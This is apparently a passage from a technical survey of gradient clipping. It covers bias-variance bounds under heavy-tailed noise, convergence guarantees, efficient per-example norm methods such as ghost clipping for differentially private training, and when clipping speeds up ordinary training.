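length of the bias ≤ G^p·C^(1−p)

For the variance, split the squared length of a clipped gradient into its p-th power and its (2−p)-th power. The p-th power is at most ‖g‖^p, because clipping never lengthens a gradient, and the (2−p)-th power is at most C^(2−p). The expected squared length is therefore at most G^p·C^(2−p), and averaging over the batch gives

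variance of the average ≤ G^p·C^(2−p)/B

The expected squared error of the clipped average, measured from the true gradient, is the squared bias plus the variance:

expected squared error ≤ G^(2p)·C^(2−2p) + G^p·C^(2−p)/B

Raising C shrinks the bias term and, when p is below 2, increases the variance term. The two terms are equal when C = G·B^(1/p), and each is then G²·B^(−2(p−1)/p).

With p = 1.5 and B = 64, this gives C = 16G, and each term is G²/16. Other thresholds give these bounds:

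| Threshold | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | G²/4 | G²/32 | 0.28G² |
| 16G | G²/16 | G²/16 | 0.13G² |
| 64G | G²/64 | G²/8 | 0.14G² |
| 256G | G²/256 | G²/4 | 0.25G² |

A threshold of about 25G minimises the total, but that minimum is less than 6% below the total at 16G. Setting the threshold several times too high raises the total less than setting it too low by the same factor. The assumption also tightens the variance limit. At C = 16G, the general limit C²/B is 4G², 64 times the limit in the table.

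The moment bound implies that the share of gradients longer than C is at most (G/C)^p. At the balanced threshold, C = G·B^(1/p), this limit equals 1/B, so the cap shortens at most one example's gradient per batch on average. In practice it often shortens many more, as in Nobile and Grohs's AlexNet run.

### What the plain average lacks

If p = 2, the variance bound is G²/B for any clipping threshold, so the plain average does at least as well as the clipped one by this measure. If p is below 2, the plain average can have infinite variance, however large the batch.

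Zhang and colleagues analyzed training on the loss θ²/2 when the gradient noise ξ has mean zero and infinite variance. A step with learning rate η uses θ + ξ in place of the true gradient θ, which changes θ to (1 − η)θ − ηξ. The expected square of the new θ includes η² times the expected square of ξ, so it is infinite for any fixed learning rate, however small.

An infinite expectation reflects rare, enormous jumps, so a typical run need not fail. The expected length of the plain average's error, without squaring, still shrinks at least as fast as B^(−(p−1)/p). *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (Hübler, Fatkhullin and He, 2024) uses this fact to analyse normalised training. The root-mean-square error of the clipped average shrinks at the same rate.

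The cap therefore helps in the worst batches rather than the typical ones. Hübler and colleagues cite a proof that, under heavy-tailed noise, the amount of unclipped training needed to guarantee success with probability 1 − δ grows at least as fast as 1/√δ. Making failure 10,000 times rarer then takes at least 100 times as much training. For clipped methods, the amount grows only with a power of log(1/δ).

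### From a good estimate to a training guarantee

Nobile and Grohs used this trade-off to prove that per-example clipping converges under heavy-tailed noise. Their threshold for the k-th example is G·k^(1/p), which rises from G to 16G across a batch of B = 64 examples when p = 1.5. The lower thresholds early in the batch add bias and the higher ones later add variance, but the expected squared error of the average is at most 8G²·B^(−2(p−1)/p).

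The rest of the proof works for any gradient estimate with a small squared error. Let H be the smoothness of the loss, meaning that the true gradient changes by at most H times the distance the parameters move. If e is the error of the estimate and the learning rate is below 1/H, a step lowers the loss by at least

(η/2)·(‖∇L‖² − ‖e‖²)

Over a whole run, the loss can't fall by more than Δ, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value. Adding up T steps with a constant learning rate therefore gives

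average of E‖∇L‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 8G²·B^(−2(p−1)/p)

Longer training shrinks only the term with T, so reducing the remaining error requires larger batches. At p = 1.5 and B = 64, that error is G²/2, which is a weak guarantee because the moment bound alone keeps the squared norm of the true gradient below G². Reducing the error to G²/100 would take batches of about 22,600 examples.

A constant threshold also gives this result. Nobile and Grohs left open whether one could achieve the optimal rate, but their convergence proof uses only the squared error of the estimate. Setting C = G·B^(1/p) for every example gives the error bound derived earlier, with a factor of 2 in place of 8. Reaching the same target of G²/100 then takes about 2,800 examples per batch. Growing thresholds are convenient because they don't depend on the batch size.

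To reach a true gradient of norm about ε, the method needs a total number of per-example gradients of order

(ΔH/ε²)·(1 + (G/ε)^(p/(p−1)))

For small ε, this grows as ε^(−4) when p = 2 and as ε^(−5) when p = 1.5, so halving ε at p = 1.5 multiplies the number of gradients by 32. The formula matches a lower bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for every algorithm that learns from noisy gradients. The match does not quite prove optimality, because the lower bound covers a wider class of problems, in which only the noise has a bounded moment and the true gradient may be large.

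Reaching this total requires very large batches. The prescribed batch size is (G²T/(ΔH))^(p/(2(p−1))). If G² equals ΔH, a run of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 examples per batch at p = 2 and a million at p = 1.5.

These bounds are averages over many possible runs, whereas someone training a large model usually has only one. Nobile and Grohs therefore also proved a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here the cap has a second use, because Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random vectors, applies to clipped gradients but not to unbounded ones. It makes a large error in any one batch exponentially unlikely, and a further argument covers all T batches at once. The remaining error becomes

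49G²·((log(1/δ) + log T + 1/4)/B)^(2(p−1)/p)

The theorem's main strength is its slow growth with 1/δ, since log(1/δ) is only 13.8 even for a one-in-a-million failure rate. The constant is less favourable. With p = 1.5, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the expression falls below the trivial limit of G² only when batches exceed about 4,800 examples.

### A test with Pareto noise

Nobile and Grohs compared per-example clipping, batch clipping and normalised SGD, which here rescales the batch average rather than each example's gradient to length 1. The test problem had ten parameters θ and loss ½‖θ‖². Every per-example gradient was θ plus noise from a symmetric Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a value larger than u falls as a power of u. That power is the tail index. Each run took 2,000 steps with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.01, and the results below are averages over ten runs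 without tuning.

| Tail index | Average gradient norm: per-example | Average gradient norm: batch clipping | Smallest gradient norm: per-example | Smallest gradient norm: batch clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.227 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| 1.5 | 0.267 | 0.566 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1.2 | 0.329 | 1.071 | 0.155 | 0.247 |

Normalised SGD performed almost exactly like batch clipping, since the noisy batch gradient was usually longer than the threshold of 1.

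Per-example clipping had a much lower average norm throughout, but at tail indices of 1.5 and 1.8 the smallest norms were nearly the same. It seems to have approached the minimum faster without getting much closer to it. This speed probably came partly from settings that allowed larger steps. Batch clipping could move the parameters by at most 0.01 per step. Per-example clipping gave the k-th example a threshold of k, and these thresholds average 32.5, so it could move the parameters by up to 0.325.

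Per-example clipping still performed better when each method was tuned separately, which removes that objection. In another 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, its average gradient norm in the unluckiest runs grew more slowly than log(1/δ), as the theory predicts.

The symmetric noise also made the test easy for per-example clipping, because the cap introduces no bias at the minimum when the noise is symmetric. The test therefore mostly measured the benefit of lower variance rather than the harm from the bias that clipping can introduce.

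Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees*, tested a harder case with asymmetric Pareto noise of tail index 1.5 and up to a million gradients per run, clipping one gradient per step. The error levelled off with fixed thresholds but kept falling when the threshold was set higher for longer runs.

The convergence theorem doesn't strictly cover the test by Nobile and Grohs. On a quadratic loss the true gradient grows without limit as θ moves away from the minimum, so no single bound G holds everywhere. In *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier work for assuming such a bound, which excludes quadratic losses. The Pareto noise is also slightly too heavy-tailed for the theorem, since with a tail index of 1.5 its moments are finite only for orders below 1.5.

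Both gaps look fixable. Nekrasova and colleagues assumed only that the probability of noise longer than u is at most (M/u)^p, for some noise level M. Pareto noise satisfies this when p equals its tail index. For p below 2, and as long as the true gradient is no longer than C/2, they obtained the same powers of C with larger constants. At p = 1.5, the bias is at most 2.8·M^p·C^(1−p), and the expected squared error of one clipped gradient is at most 4.9·M^p·C^(2−p).

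### Batch clipping and normalised steps

Much of the theory of clipping treats the gradient at each step as one random vector, without specifying how many examples produced it. For a batch of one, these results apply to both batch and per-example clipping. With larger batches the two methods differ, because batch clipping averages the gradients before capping them, which reduces the noise that causes the bias.

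Zhang and colleagues proved that clipping a single random gradient at each step achieves the optimal power of ε. Nguyen and colleagues proved that this holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, assuming a bounded moment only for the noise. According to Hübler and colleagues, such results for clipping are not optimal in other quantities, such as Δ and the noise level.

Hübler and colleagues closed that gap with normalised SGD. Every step has a fixed length, so a huge batch gradient can turn a step in the wrong direction but can't make it longer. With the right learning rate and batch size, the average norm of the true gradient is at most 6·√(ΔH/T), which matches the lower bound's dependence on every quantity. They also gave settings that work without any knowledge of the problem but require more samples. They showed that momentum can replace large batches in the results that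 hold in expectation, but could not extend their high-probability proof to momentum.

The normalised guarantee covers the average norm of the true gradient, whereas the per-example guarantee covers the average squared norm, which gives more weight to steps where the gradient is large. The methods themselves differ in this respect, not just their guarantees. Hübler and colleagues constructed a loss on which normalised SGD, with its optimal settings, has a root-mean-square gradient norm of at least (2/3)·T^(1/4)·√(ΔH/T) over T steps. For 10,000 steps, the factor T^(1/4) is 10.

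| Method | Gradients needed at p = 1.5 | Guarantee covers | Settings that require knowledge of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch clipping | Order ε^(−5), other factors not optimal | Average squared norm | Threshold, learning rate |
| Normalised SGD, tuned | Order ε^(−5), optimal | Average norm | Learning rate, batch size |
| Normalised SGD, untuned | Order ε^(−6) | Average norm | None |
| Per-example clipping, growing thresholds | Order ε^(−5), matches the lower bound | Average squared norm | Thresholds, learning rate, batch size |

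Nobile and Grohs criticise normalised SGD because its best learning rate depends on Δ. Their own optimal batch size also depends on Δ, although their basic theorem holds for any batch size. Their bound on the squared norm depends less strongly on the failure probability δ than the strongest batch-clipping result they cite. At p = 1.5, it grows as log(1/δ)^(2/3), compared with log(1/δ)³ for that result.

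These rates alone are not a strong argument for either kind of clipping. In *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods*, Chuan He (2025) points out that unclipped methods reach comparable rates on convex problems, including plain stochastic gradient descent when the parameters stay within a bounded region. He adds that normalised methods reach comparable rates on non-convex problems. The remaining arguments for the cap come from high-probability guarantees and from noise with more structure than a bounded moment.

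### Growing thresholds and constant ones

Nobile and Grohs list three main limits to their analysis. It assumes a moment bound on the gradients themselves, not just on their noise. Setting the thresholds optimally requires a lower bound on p and an upper bound on G, though other settings still converge, but at slower rates. The theory uses growing thresholds, but a constant threshold worked slightly better in their AlexNet experiments.

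In theory, the threshold must be high because averaging gradients reduces variance but not the bias from clipping. As a method averages more gradients, within a batch or over many steps, the bias must shrink along with the variance. Koloskova and colleagues had already shown for p = 2 that a fixed threshold leaves an error that smaller steps can't remove. Nekrasova and colleagues extended this to heavier tails. For any fixed C, they constructed a one-parameter convex problem on which clipped training never approaches the minimum. In that problem, the slope of the loss is smaller than the clipping bias, so the average clipped gradient pushes the parameter in the same direction everywhere, away from the minimum.

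If training starts at a distance R from the minimum and C is at least M, the expected excess loss on this problem stays above a constant times R·M^p/C^(p−1), provided this bound is not too large compared with H·R². This holds for every predetermined learning-rate schedule. The constant is only 1/384 at p = 1.5, so the unavoidable error may be small in practice. Setting the threshold proportional to K^(1/p) for a run of K steps, and keeping it constant during the run, restores convergence at the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. At p = 1.5, K^(1/p) is 10,000 for a run of a million steps.

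Practitioners do nearly the opposite of the theory, in which thresholds grow and clipping should become rarer. Hübler and colleagues trained a recurrent language model on two small text collections and found that the best batch-clipping thresholds were 0.25 and 0.15. The share of clipped batches rose during training until every batch was clipped. From then on, the method was equivalent to normalised SGD, which reached a similar training loss with one fewer setting to tune.

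Newer proofs have narrowed the gap. *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) lets the threshold grow as √(log t) after t steps when p = 2, where earlier work used t^(1/4). After a million steps, √(log t) is about 4 and t^(1/4) is about 32.

Near-symmetric noise could explain more of it. Chuan He analysed coordinate-wise clipping and showed that if the two tails of the noise nearly balance, the bias falls with the threshold C as C^(−p) instead of C^(1−p). At p = 1.5, reducing the bias to a tenth then requires a threshold about 5 times as high, compared with 100 times for arbitrary noise. The result also covers noise with tails so heavy that it has no finite mean, in which case the average of unclipped gradients may not converge.

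## How per-example norms are computed without storing every gradient

Per-example clipping needs the norm of every example's gradient, but ordinary training computes only the average gradient. The simplest solution is to compute and store each example's gradient separately. For a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, one gradient takes about 0.5 GB at four bytes per value, so the gradients for a batch of 64 examples take about 32 GB. Ordinary training stores a single 0.5 GB gradient, whatever the batch size.

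Processing the examples one at a time avoids storing every gradient. The computer finds one gradient, clips it, adds it to a running total and discards it. But GPUs get most of their speed from handling many examples in parallel, so this is very slow. In *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, Lee and Kifer (2020) computed per-example gradients for batches of 128 up to 54 to 94 times faster, depending on the model.

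Faster methods work because clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which often takes much less computation to find than the gradient itself.

### The norm shortcut

A linear layer multiplies its input vector, the activation a, by a matrix of weights. During the backward pass, the software computes the layer's backpropagated error e, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the outer product of the two vectors, a table containing every entry of a times every entry of e. The sum of its squared entries factorises into ‖a‖²·‖e‖², so

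norm of the layer's gradient = ‖a‖·‖e‖

For an activation of (3, 4) and an error of (1, 2, 2), the gradient has entries 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, whose squares sum to 225, so its norm is 15. The shortcut gets the same result by multiplying the activation's norm, 5, by the error's norm, 3. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the shortcut uses 3,840 numbers already available in the backward pass, instead of computing a gradient with 2.4 million entries.

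Goodfellow (2015) described this shortcut in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, a year before DP-SGD appeared. Goodfellow intended it for finding examples with large gradients and sampling them more often. If the layer also has biases (constants added to its outputs), Goodfellow treats them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The activation above then becomes (3, 4, 1), and the gradient norm rises to 15.3.

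The gradient norm over the whole model is the square root of the sum of the squares of each layer's gradient norm. For example, two layers with norms of 15 and 8 give a total norm of 17.

### Sequences and images

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so an example's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position. The outer products can reinforce or cancel one another. Suppose a second position has activation (4, 3) and error (2, 1, 2). Its outer product also has norm 15, but the sum of the two has norm 28.9. If the second error were (−2, −1, −2), the sum would have norm 8.1.

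The norm therefore depends on how each position relates to every other. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended the shortcut to this case. For a sequence of N positions,

squared norm = Σ ⟨a_i, a_j⟩·⟨e_i, e_j⟩

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions i and j, including each position paired with itself. In the example, the two self-pairs contribute 225 each. The inner products between the positions are 24 for the activations and 8 for the errors, so the two cross-pairs contribute 192 each, for a total of 834, or 28.9².

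For an example of N tokens, a standard implementation stores two N-by-N tables of inner products, or 2N² numbers. Storing the gradient takes one number per weight in the layer. Using the tables instead saves a lot of memory on GPT-2's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors and has about 38 million weights. Even at the model's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the tables hold only 2.1 million numbers.

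For long sequences, the shortcut takes more memory than storing each example's gradient. At 4,096 tokens the tables hold 34 million numbers, twice the number of weights in the largest linear layer of Llama 3.2 1B. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule that the shortcut saves memory only when 2N² is less than the number of weights in the layer, where N is the sequence length. In a square layer of width n, that means up to about N = 0.7n. The paper's operation counts imply that the shortcut saves computation only up to N = 0.5n.

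Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, reach these limits sooner. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extended the shortcut to these networks.

Each location in a layer's output counts as a position, so an early layer can have tens of thousands of positions, even though it has very few weights. For the first layer of the classifier VGG11, Bu and colleagues give 2N² as 5 billion, while the layer has 1,700 weights. Training ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs in batches of 32 used more than 40 GB of memory with the shortcut and 2.5 GB with stored gradients.

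Each layer can use whichever method needs less memory. For one ImageNet photograph, finding the norm in ResNet-18 requires space for 399 million numbers if every layer uses the shortcut, 11.5 million if every layer stores its gradient, and 1 million if the method is chosen layer by layer.

### Ghost clipping

Once the norms are known, computing the clipped sum doesn't require separate gradients either. Multiplying an example's loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant. If two examples have gradient norms of 15 and 2 and the threshold is C = 3, clipping multiplies the first gradient by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying the first loss by 0.2, adding the second loss, and taking the gradient of the total gives exactly the clipped sum.

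Lee and Kifer used this to clip with two backward passes. Their method forms the per-example gradients of one layer at a time, records their norms and discards them before moving to the next layer. Li and colleagues replaced that step with the norm shortcut and called the result ghost clipping, because the per-example gradients never appear in memory. It works as follows:

1. Run the batch through the model and keep each layer's activations.
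2. Run a first backward pass. At each layer, combine the activations and errors to get every example's squared gradient norm, and add these up across layers.
3. Compute each example's factor, min(1, C/‖g_i‖), and multiply its loss by that factor, treating the factor as a constant.
4. Run a second, ordinary backward pass on the sum of the reweighted losses, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients. Divide by B for the average.

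Apart from rounding, the result is the same as with stored gradients, so every guarantee of per-example clipping still holds. Li and colleagues found ghost clipping three times as memory-efficient as storing the gradients, and almost as efficient as ordinary training on sequences of typical length. On GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, it processed examples about 10% faster than Lee and Kifer's method. Storing the gradients failed for this model on a 24 GB GPU, even with one example at a time.

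### Removing the second pass

For each weight and position, ordinary training performs about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass (two to compute errors and two to compute weight gradients), or six in total. Ghost clipping runs the backward pass twice, which raises the total to about ten, plus the operations needed to compute the norms.

Bu and colleagues brought this back to six with a method called book-keeping, which saves the errors from the first pass instead of recomputing them. Scaling an example's loss scales all its errors by the same factor, so the software can multiply each example's saved errors by its clipping factor and combine them with the activations to get the sum of the clipped gradients. The first pass can also skip the unclipped weight gradients because they aren't needed. Goodfellow had already suggested rescaling the errors and repeating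 only the last step of backpropagation.

| Method | Backward passes | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | One per example | Almost none |
| Stored gradients | 1 | Every example's gradient for the whole model |
| Lee and Kifer's method | 2 | Every example's gradient for one layer |
| Ghost clipping | 2 | 2N² numbers per example for one layer |
| Book-keeping | 1 | As for ghost clipping, plus the saved errors of all layers |

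Book-keeping ran at 83% of the speed of ordinary training on GPT-2-large, 77% on the language model RoBERTa-large and 76% on the image model BEiT-large. Bu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how PyTorch, the software framework they used, lets programs intercept activations and errors.

### Estimating the norm for long texts

Even the layer-by-layer choice becomes resource-intensive when the layers are large and the texts are long. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi et al., 2026) estimates the norm instead of computing it exactly. The method multiplies the errors by a random matrix that compresses them to k numbers per position, then combines these with the activations. The result has far fewer entries than the full gradient, and its squared length equals the true squared norm on average.

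For the largest linear layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with k = 32 and texts of 4,096 tokens, this cut peak memory by 39% and the computation for the norm by 98%. The activations and errors took up most of the remaining memory.

If the estimated norm is too low, the clipped gradient can be longer than C, so the cap is no longer strict. In the worst case, where the gradient is a single outer product, the estimated squared norm has a standard deviation of 25% of the true value at k = 32. Private training can compensate for the occasional gradient that exceeds the cap by adding more noise, but training without noise cannot. Ullah and colleagues proved a privacy guarantee that accounts for the random errors, and at their strictest privacy setting it raised the noise multiplier from 4.07 to 4.35. At two looser settings, results on classification, summarisation and question answering stayed close to those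 with exact norms.

### Layers that share weights

Many language models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. An example's gradient for this matrix is the sum of two contributions, one from each use. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that ghost clipping assumes the squared norms of separate layers add up to the total squared norm. This assumption fails when weights are shared, because the squared norm also includes twice the inner product of the two contributions.

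Leaving out this term can make the computed norm too small. Two contributions of norm 5 in the same direction have a combined norm of 10, but the square root of the sum of their squares is only 7.1. Clipping by this smaller norm can leave a gradient up to 1.41 times as long as the cap C. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) derives a formula for the missing term that also avoids forming the gradient, and calls the method phantom clipping.

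### What current libraries offer

Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021), originally stored every gradient. It now also offers ghost clipping for linear layers and uses Lee and Kifer's method for the others. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* compares the options by training only 7.6 million parameters in BERT's last layers, with batches of 128.

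| Method | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.04 GB | 0.55 s |
| Stored gradients | 4.55 GB | 0.68 s |
| Lee and Kifer's method | 3.6 GB | 0.75 s |
| Ghost clipping | 1.32 GB | 0.67 s |

Ghost clipping can be slower than storing every example's gradient. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* reports on fine-tuning Llama-3 8B with LoRA on eight GPUs. Ordinary training processed about 18,300 tokens per second, compared with 17,500 when storing per-example gradients and 11,600 with ghost clipping. Only 6.8 million parameters were trainable, so each example's gradient took just 27 MB. Ghost clipping's second backward pass, however, had to go through all 8 billion parameters because the LoRA matrices are spread throughout the model.

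Storing per-example gradients isn't feasible when most of the parameters are trainable. Opacus can fully fine-tune Llama-3 8B with ghost clipping if it splits the model's parameters across the GPUs. It then processes about 6,400 tokens per second on the same kind of machine. This split version doesn't support shared weights, so PyTorch's engineers froze the embedding layers.

The clipping function in Optax, a JAX library, takes per-example gradients that the user has already computed and stored, so it saves no memory.

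The exact methods don't depend on privacy noise, so they work equally well in ordinary training. Nobile and Grohs argue that fast norm computation now makes per-example clipping practical there too.

### Capping groups of examples

Micro-batch clipping doesn't need per-example norms, because it caps only the average gradient of each group of m examples. Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) describe a per-core version in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*. It caps each processor's average gradient before the processors combine their results, so the only extra work is computing one norm per processor.

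This is per-example clipping when each processor holds one example, and batch clipping when one processor holds the whole batch. In between, with m examples per processor, replacing one example can change one capped average by at most 2C, and so the final average by at most 2Cm/B. That is m times the limit for per-example clipping with the same threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that sets the threshold at each step to the smallest norm among the processors' averages. This leaves one less setting to tune, but an example's influence no longer has a fixed limit, because an example that changes the smallest norm changes the threshold for every processor, and so the contributions of all the other examples.

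Gradients can also be clipped in groups when a GPU is too small for the whole batch and processes it in parts, adding up the gradients. Nobile and Grohs did this when training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, clipping each part's gradient before adding it to the total, with almost no overhead.

Group clipping can still support a formal privacy guarantee. *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) treats each fixed group of examples as a single record, which gives the same guarantee for the same noise multiplier. But a batch of B examples in groups of m yields only B/m capped vectors, so at the same threshold the noise in the average is m times as large. Group averages are usually shorter than single gradients, which allows a lower threshold and offsets some of the added noise.

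The same team also wanted group clipping so that they could use batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers. Batch normalisation rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch, so one example's loss depends on the others and its gradient no longer reflects its influence alone. Capping the batch average let them train a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, but they used a noise multiplier of only 0.019 and acknowledge that this gives weak privacy.

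### Capping each layer separately

The usual cap applies to an example's gradient norm over the whole model, so the software can't clip any layer's gradient until the backward pass has reached every layer. If the model is split across devices, the devices must also exchange their norms. Layer-wise clipping gives each layer its own cap, so the software can clip and sum a layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass reaches that layer. A per-device cap works the same way but treats all the layers on a device as one block. According to *FlashDP* (2025), ghost clipping adapts easily to separate caps.

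One example's influence remains limited, but if each of L layers has a threshold of C, the example's whole gradient can be as long as C√L. Nguyen and colleagues show that when the noise in each layer is proportional to that layer's threshold, keeping the same privacy guarantee requires a noise multiplier √L times as large, or four times as large for 16 layers. Grouping layers into fewer blocks makes this increase smaller.

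Layer-wise clipping also changes the direction of each example's gradient, which ordinary per-example clipping preserves. If an example's gradient has norm 6 in one layer and 0.5 in another, clipping each layer at 1 reduces the ratio between them from 12 to 2. The speed advantage of layer-wise clipping is small on a single device, since *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (2023) reports that computing whole-model norms with book-keeping takes under 10% more memory and slows training by about 20% for large models.

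### Bounding gradients without clipping them

Another approach is to limit the two factors in the norm shortcut instead of their product. In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) cap each layer's inputs in the forward pass and its errors in the backward pass. In a linear layer with one position per example, an input cap of 4 and an error cap of 2 keep the gradient's norm at or below 8. This strictly limits each example's influence, but capping the inputs changes the model's predictions as well as its updates.

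Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, build networks whose gradients can't exceed a known length. Their method requires input data of bounded length, a loss whose slope with respect to the network's outputs is bounded (as it is for cross-entropy), and layers that each stretch differences between their inputs by at most a fixed factor K. After every update, the software adjusts the weights to restore the last condition.

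The gradient bound is then calculated much like backpropagation, but with one number per layer instead of vectors. A forward pass finds the largest possible input to each layer, and a backward pass finds the largest possible error. Their product, times a constant for the type of layer, bounds that layer's gradient. The calculation doesn't involve individual examples, so training can use the ordinary batch average.

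The choice of K is critical in deep networks. When K is above 1, the bound grows in proportion to K^D for a network of D layers. At K = 1.1 and 100 layers, that factor is about 14,000, and private training would need proportionally more noise. When K is below 1, the signal from the input fades and the network barely learns. When K is exactly 1, the bound for linear layers without biases grows only as √D, a factor of 10 for 100 layers.

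This approach still strictly limits each example's influence, and it has no clipping bias because it leaves every gradient unchanged. However, it restricts which functions the network can represent. The limit must also cover the worst possible input, so the noise may be far larger than typical gradients require.

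## When capping helps ordinary training

Without a privacy requirement, capping each example's gradient is worthwhile only if it improves training enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Marshall and colleagues worked out when a cap speeds up linear regression with one new example per step. With one example per batch, per-example clipping and batch clipping are the same operation.

### A test for linear regression

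In this model the inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero. Each target is ⟨x, θ*⟩, the prediction of the best possible parameters θ*, plus independent label noise with mean zero. The error ℓ is the prediction minus the target, and the gradient is ℓ·x. In high dimensions the inputs all have nearly the same length, so capping the gradient's norm at C is nearly the same as capping the size of the error at C/‖x‖. We call this limit the cut-off.

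Two factors describe the effect of the cap:

μ = length of the expected clipped gradient / length of the true gradient

ν = mean square of the clipped errors / mean square of the raw errors

μ is the share of average progress that remains after clipping, and ν is the share of the noise that remains. For Gaussian inputs, μ equals the average slope of the clipping function, by Stein's lemma. That slope is 1 for errors within the cut-off and 0 beyond it, so μ is the share of examples that clipping leaves unchanged.

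To see how the factors affect training, suppose the d coordinates of x are independent with variance 1. Let R be the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, and V the variance of the label noise. One step with learning rate η changes R on average by

−2ημR + ½η²dν(2R + V)

The first term is progress along the true gradient. The second is the damage from random scatter, since a step based on one example has a squared length of about η²d times the squared clipped error. Without clipping, μ and ν are both 1.

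The learning rate that lowers the loss fastest is η = 2μR/(dν(2R + V)). At that rate, the expected drop in one step is

(μ²/ν)·2R²/(d(2R + V))

Dividing the learning rate by μ restores the progress that clipping removed and multiplies the scatter by ν/μ² compared with unclipped training. Clipping therefore speeds training only if μ²/ν exceeds 1, provided each method uses its own best learning rate. Marshall and colleagues extended this result to inputs whose coordinates have unequal variances. If the ratio is above 1 at any point in the run, the clipped run ends with a lower loss. If it never exceeds 1, unclipped training with learning rate ημ does at least as well as any clipped run.

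Stability depends on a different ratio, μ/ν. The expected loss rises once η exceeds 4μR/(dν(2R + V)), so clipping widens the range of stable learning rates if μ/ν exceeds 1. Since μ is at most 1, any cap that speeds up training also widens this range, but many caps widen it without speeding up training. For very small thresholds, μ shrinks in proportion to C and ν in proportion to C², so μ/ν can grow without limit, though much of the extra range only compensates for shorter gradients.

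### Gaussian noise and occasional large errors

If the label noise is Gaussian as well, no threshold passes the speed test. The error ℓ is then Gaussian, and the average input among examples with a given error is proportional to that error, so μ equals E[clip(ℓ)·ℓ]/E[ℓ²], where clip(ℓ) is the error after clipping. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E[clip(ℓ)·ℓ])² ≤ E[clip(ℓ)²]·E[ℓ²], so μ² ≤ ν.

In this case an error twice as large also contains twice as much information about how to move the parameters. Ordinary training already weights examples in proportion to their errors, and capping the large errors discards signal along with noise. As the threshold approaches zero, μ²/ν falls to 2/π (about 0.64), so training at its best learning rate makes 64% as much progress per step as it would without capping.

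Occasional large label errors change the result. The first row of the table below has Gaussian label errors with a standard deviation of 1. In the other rows, 10% of the labels are wrong by 10 in either direction and the rest are exact. "Model error" is the standard deviation of the error that comes from the model's imperfect parameters.

| Label noise | Model error | Cut-off | μ | ν | μ²/ν (speed) | μ/ν (stability) |
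|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | – | 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| 10% wrong by 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| 10% wrong by 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 10% wrong by 10 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Early in training, when the model's own errors are as large as the label errors, a large error is weak evidence that the label is wrong, and capping errors at 2 slows training slightly. Once the model error has fallen to 1, about 70% of the errors above 2 come from wrong labels, and these are far larger than the rest of the errors above 2. Capping at 2 then removes 89% of the noise and only 14% of the progress. Marshall and colleagues proved more generally that, with this kind of noise, some threshold always speeds training once the excess loss is low enough.

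The last row shows that a badly placed cap can do harm. A cut-off of 9.7 shortens almost every error from a wrong label, but only slightly. These examples then all pull on the model with the same force whatever it predicts for them, so their pulls lose all information about the model but keep nearly all of their noise. A cut-off of 2 at the same stage would give a speed ratio of about 20.

The best threshold therefore changes during training. Marshall and colleagues proposed keeping the threshold proportional to the root-mean-square error, so that the proportion is the only new setting to tune. In simulations where 20% of the examples had wrong labels, clipped training learned faster and reached a lower loss than unclipped training, and this simple schedule did about as well as choosing the best threshold at every step. Neither schedule helped when the noise was Gaussian.

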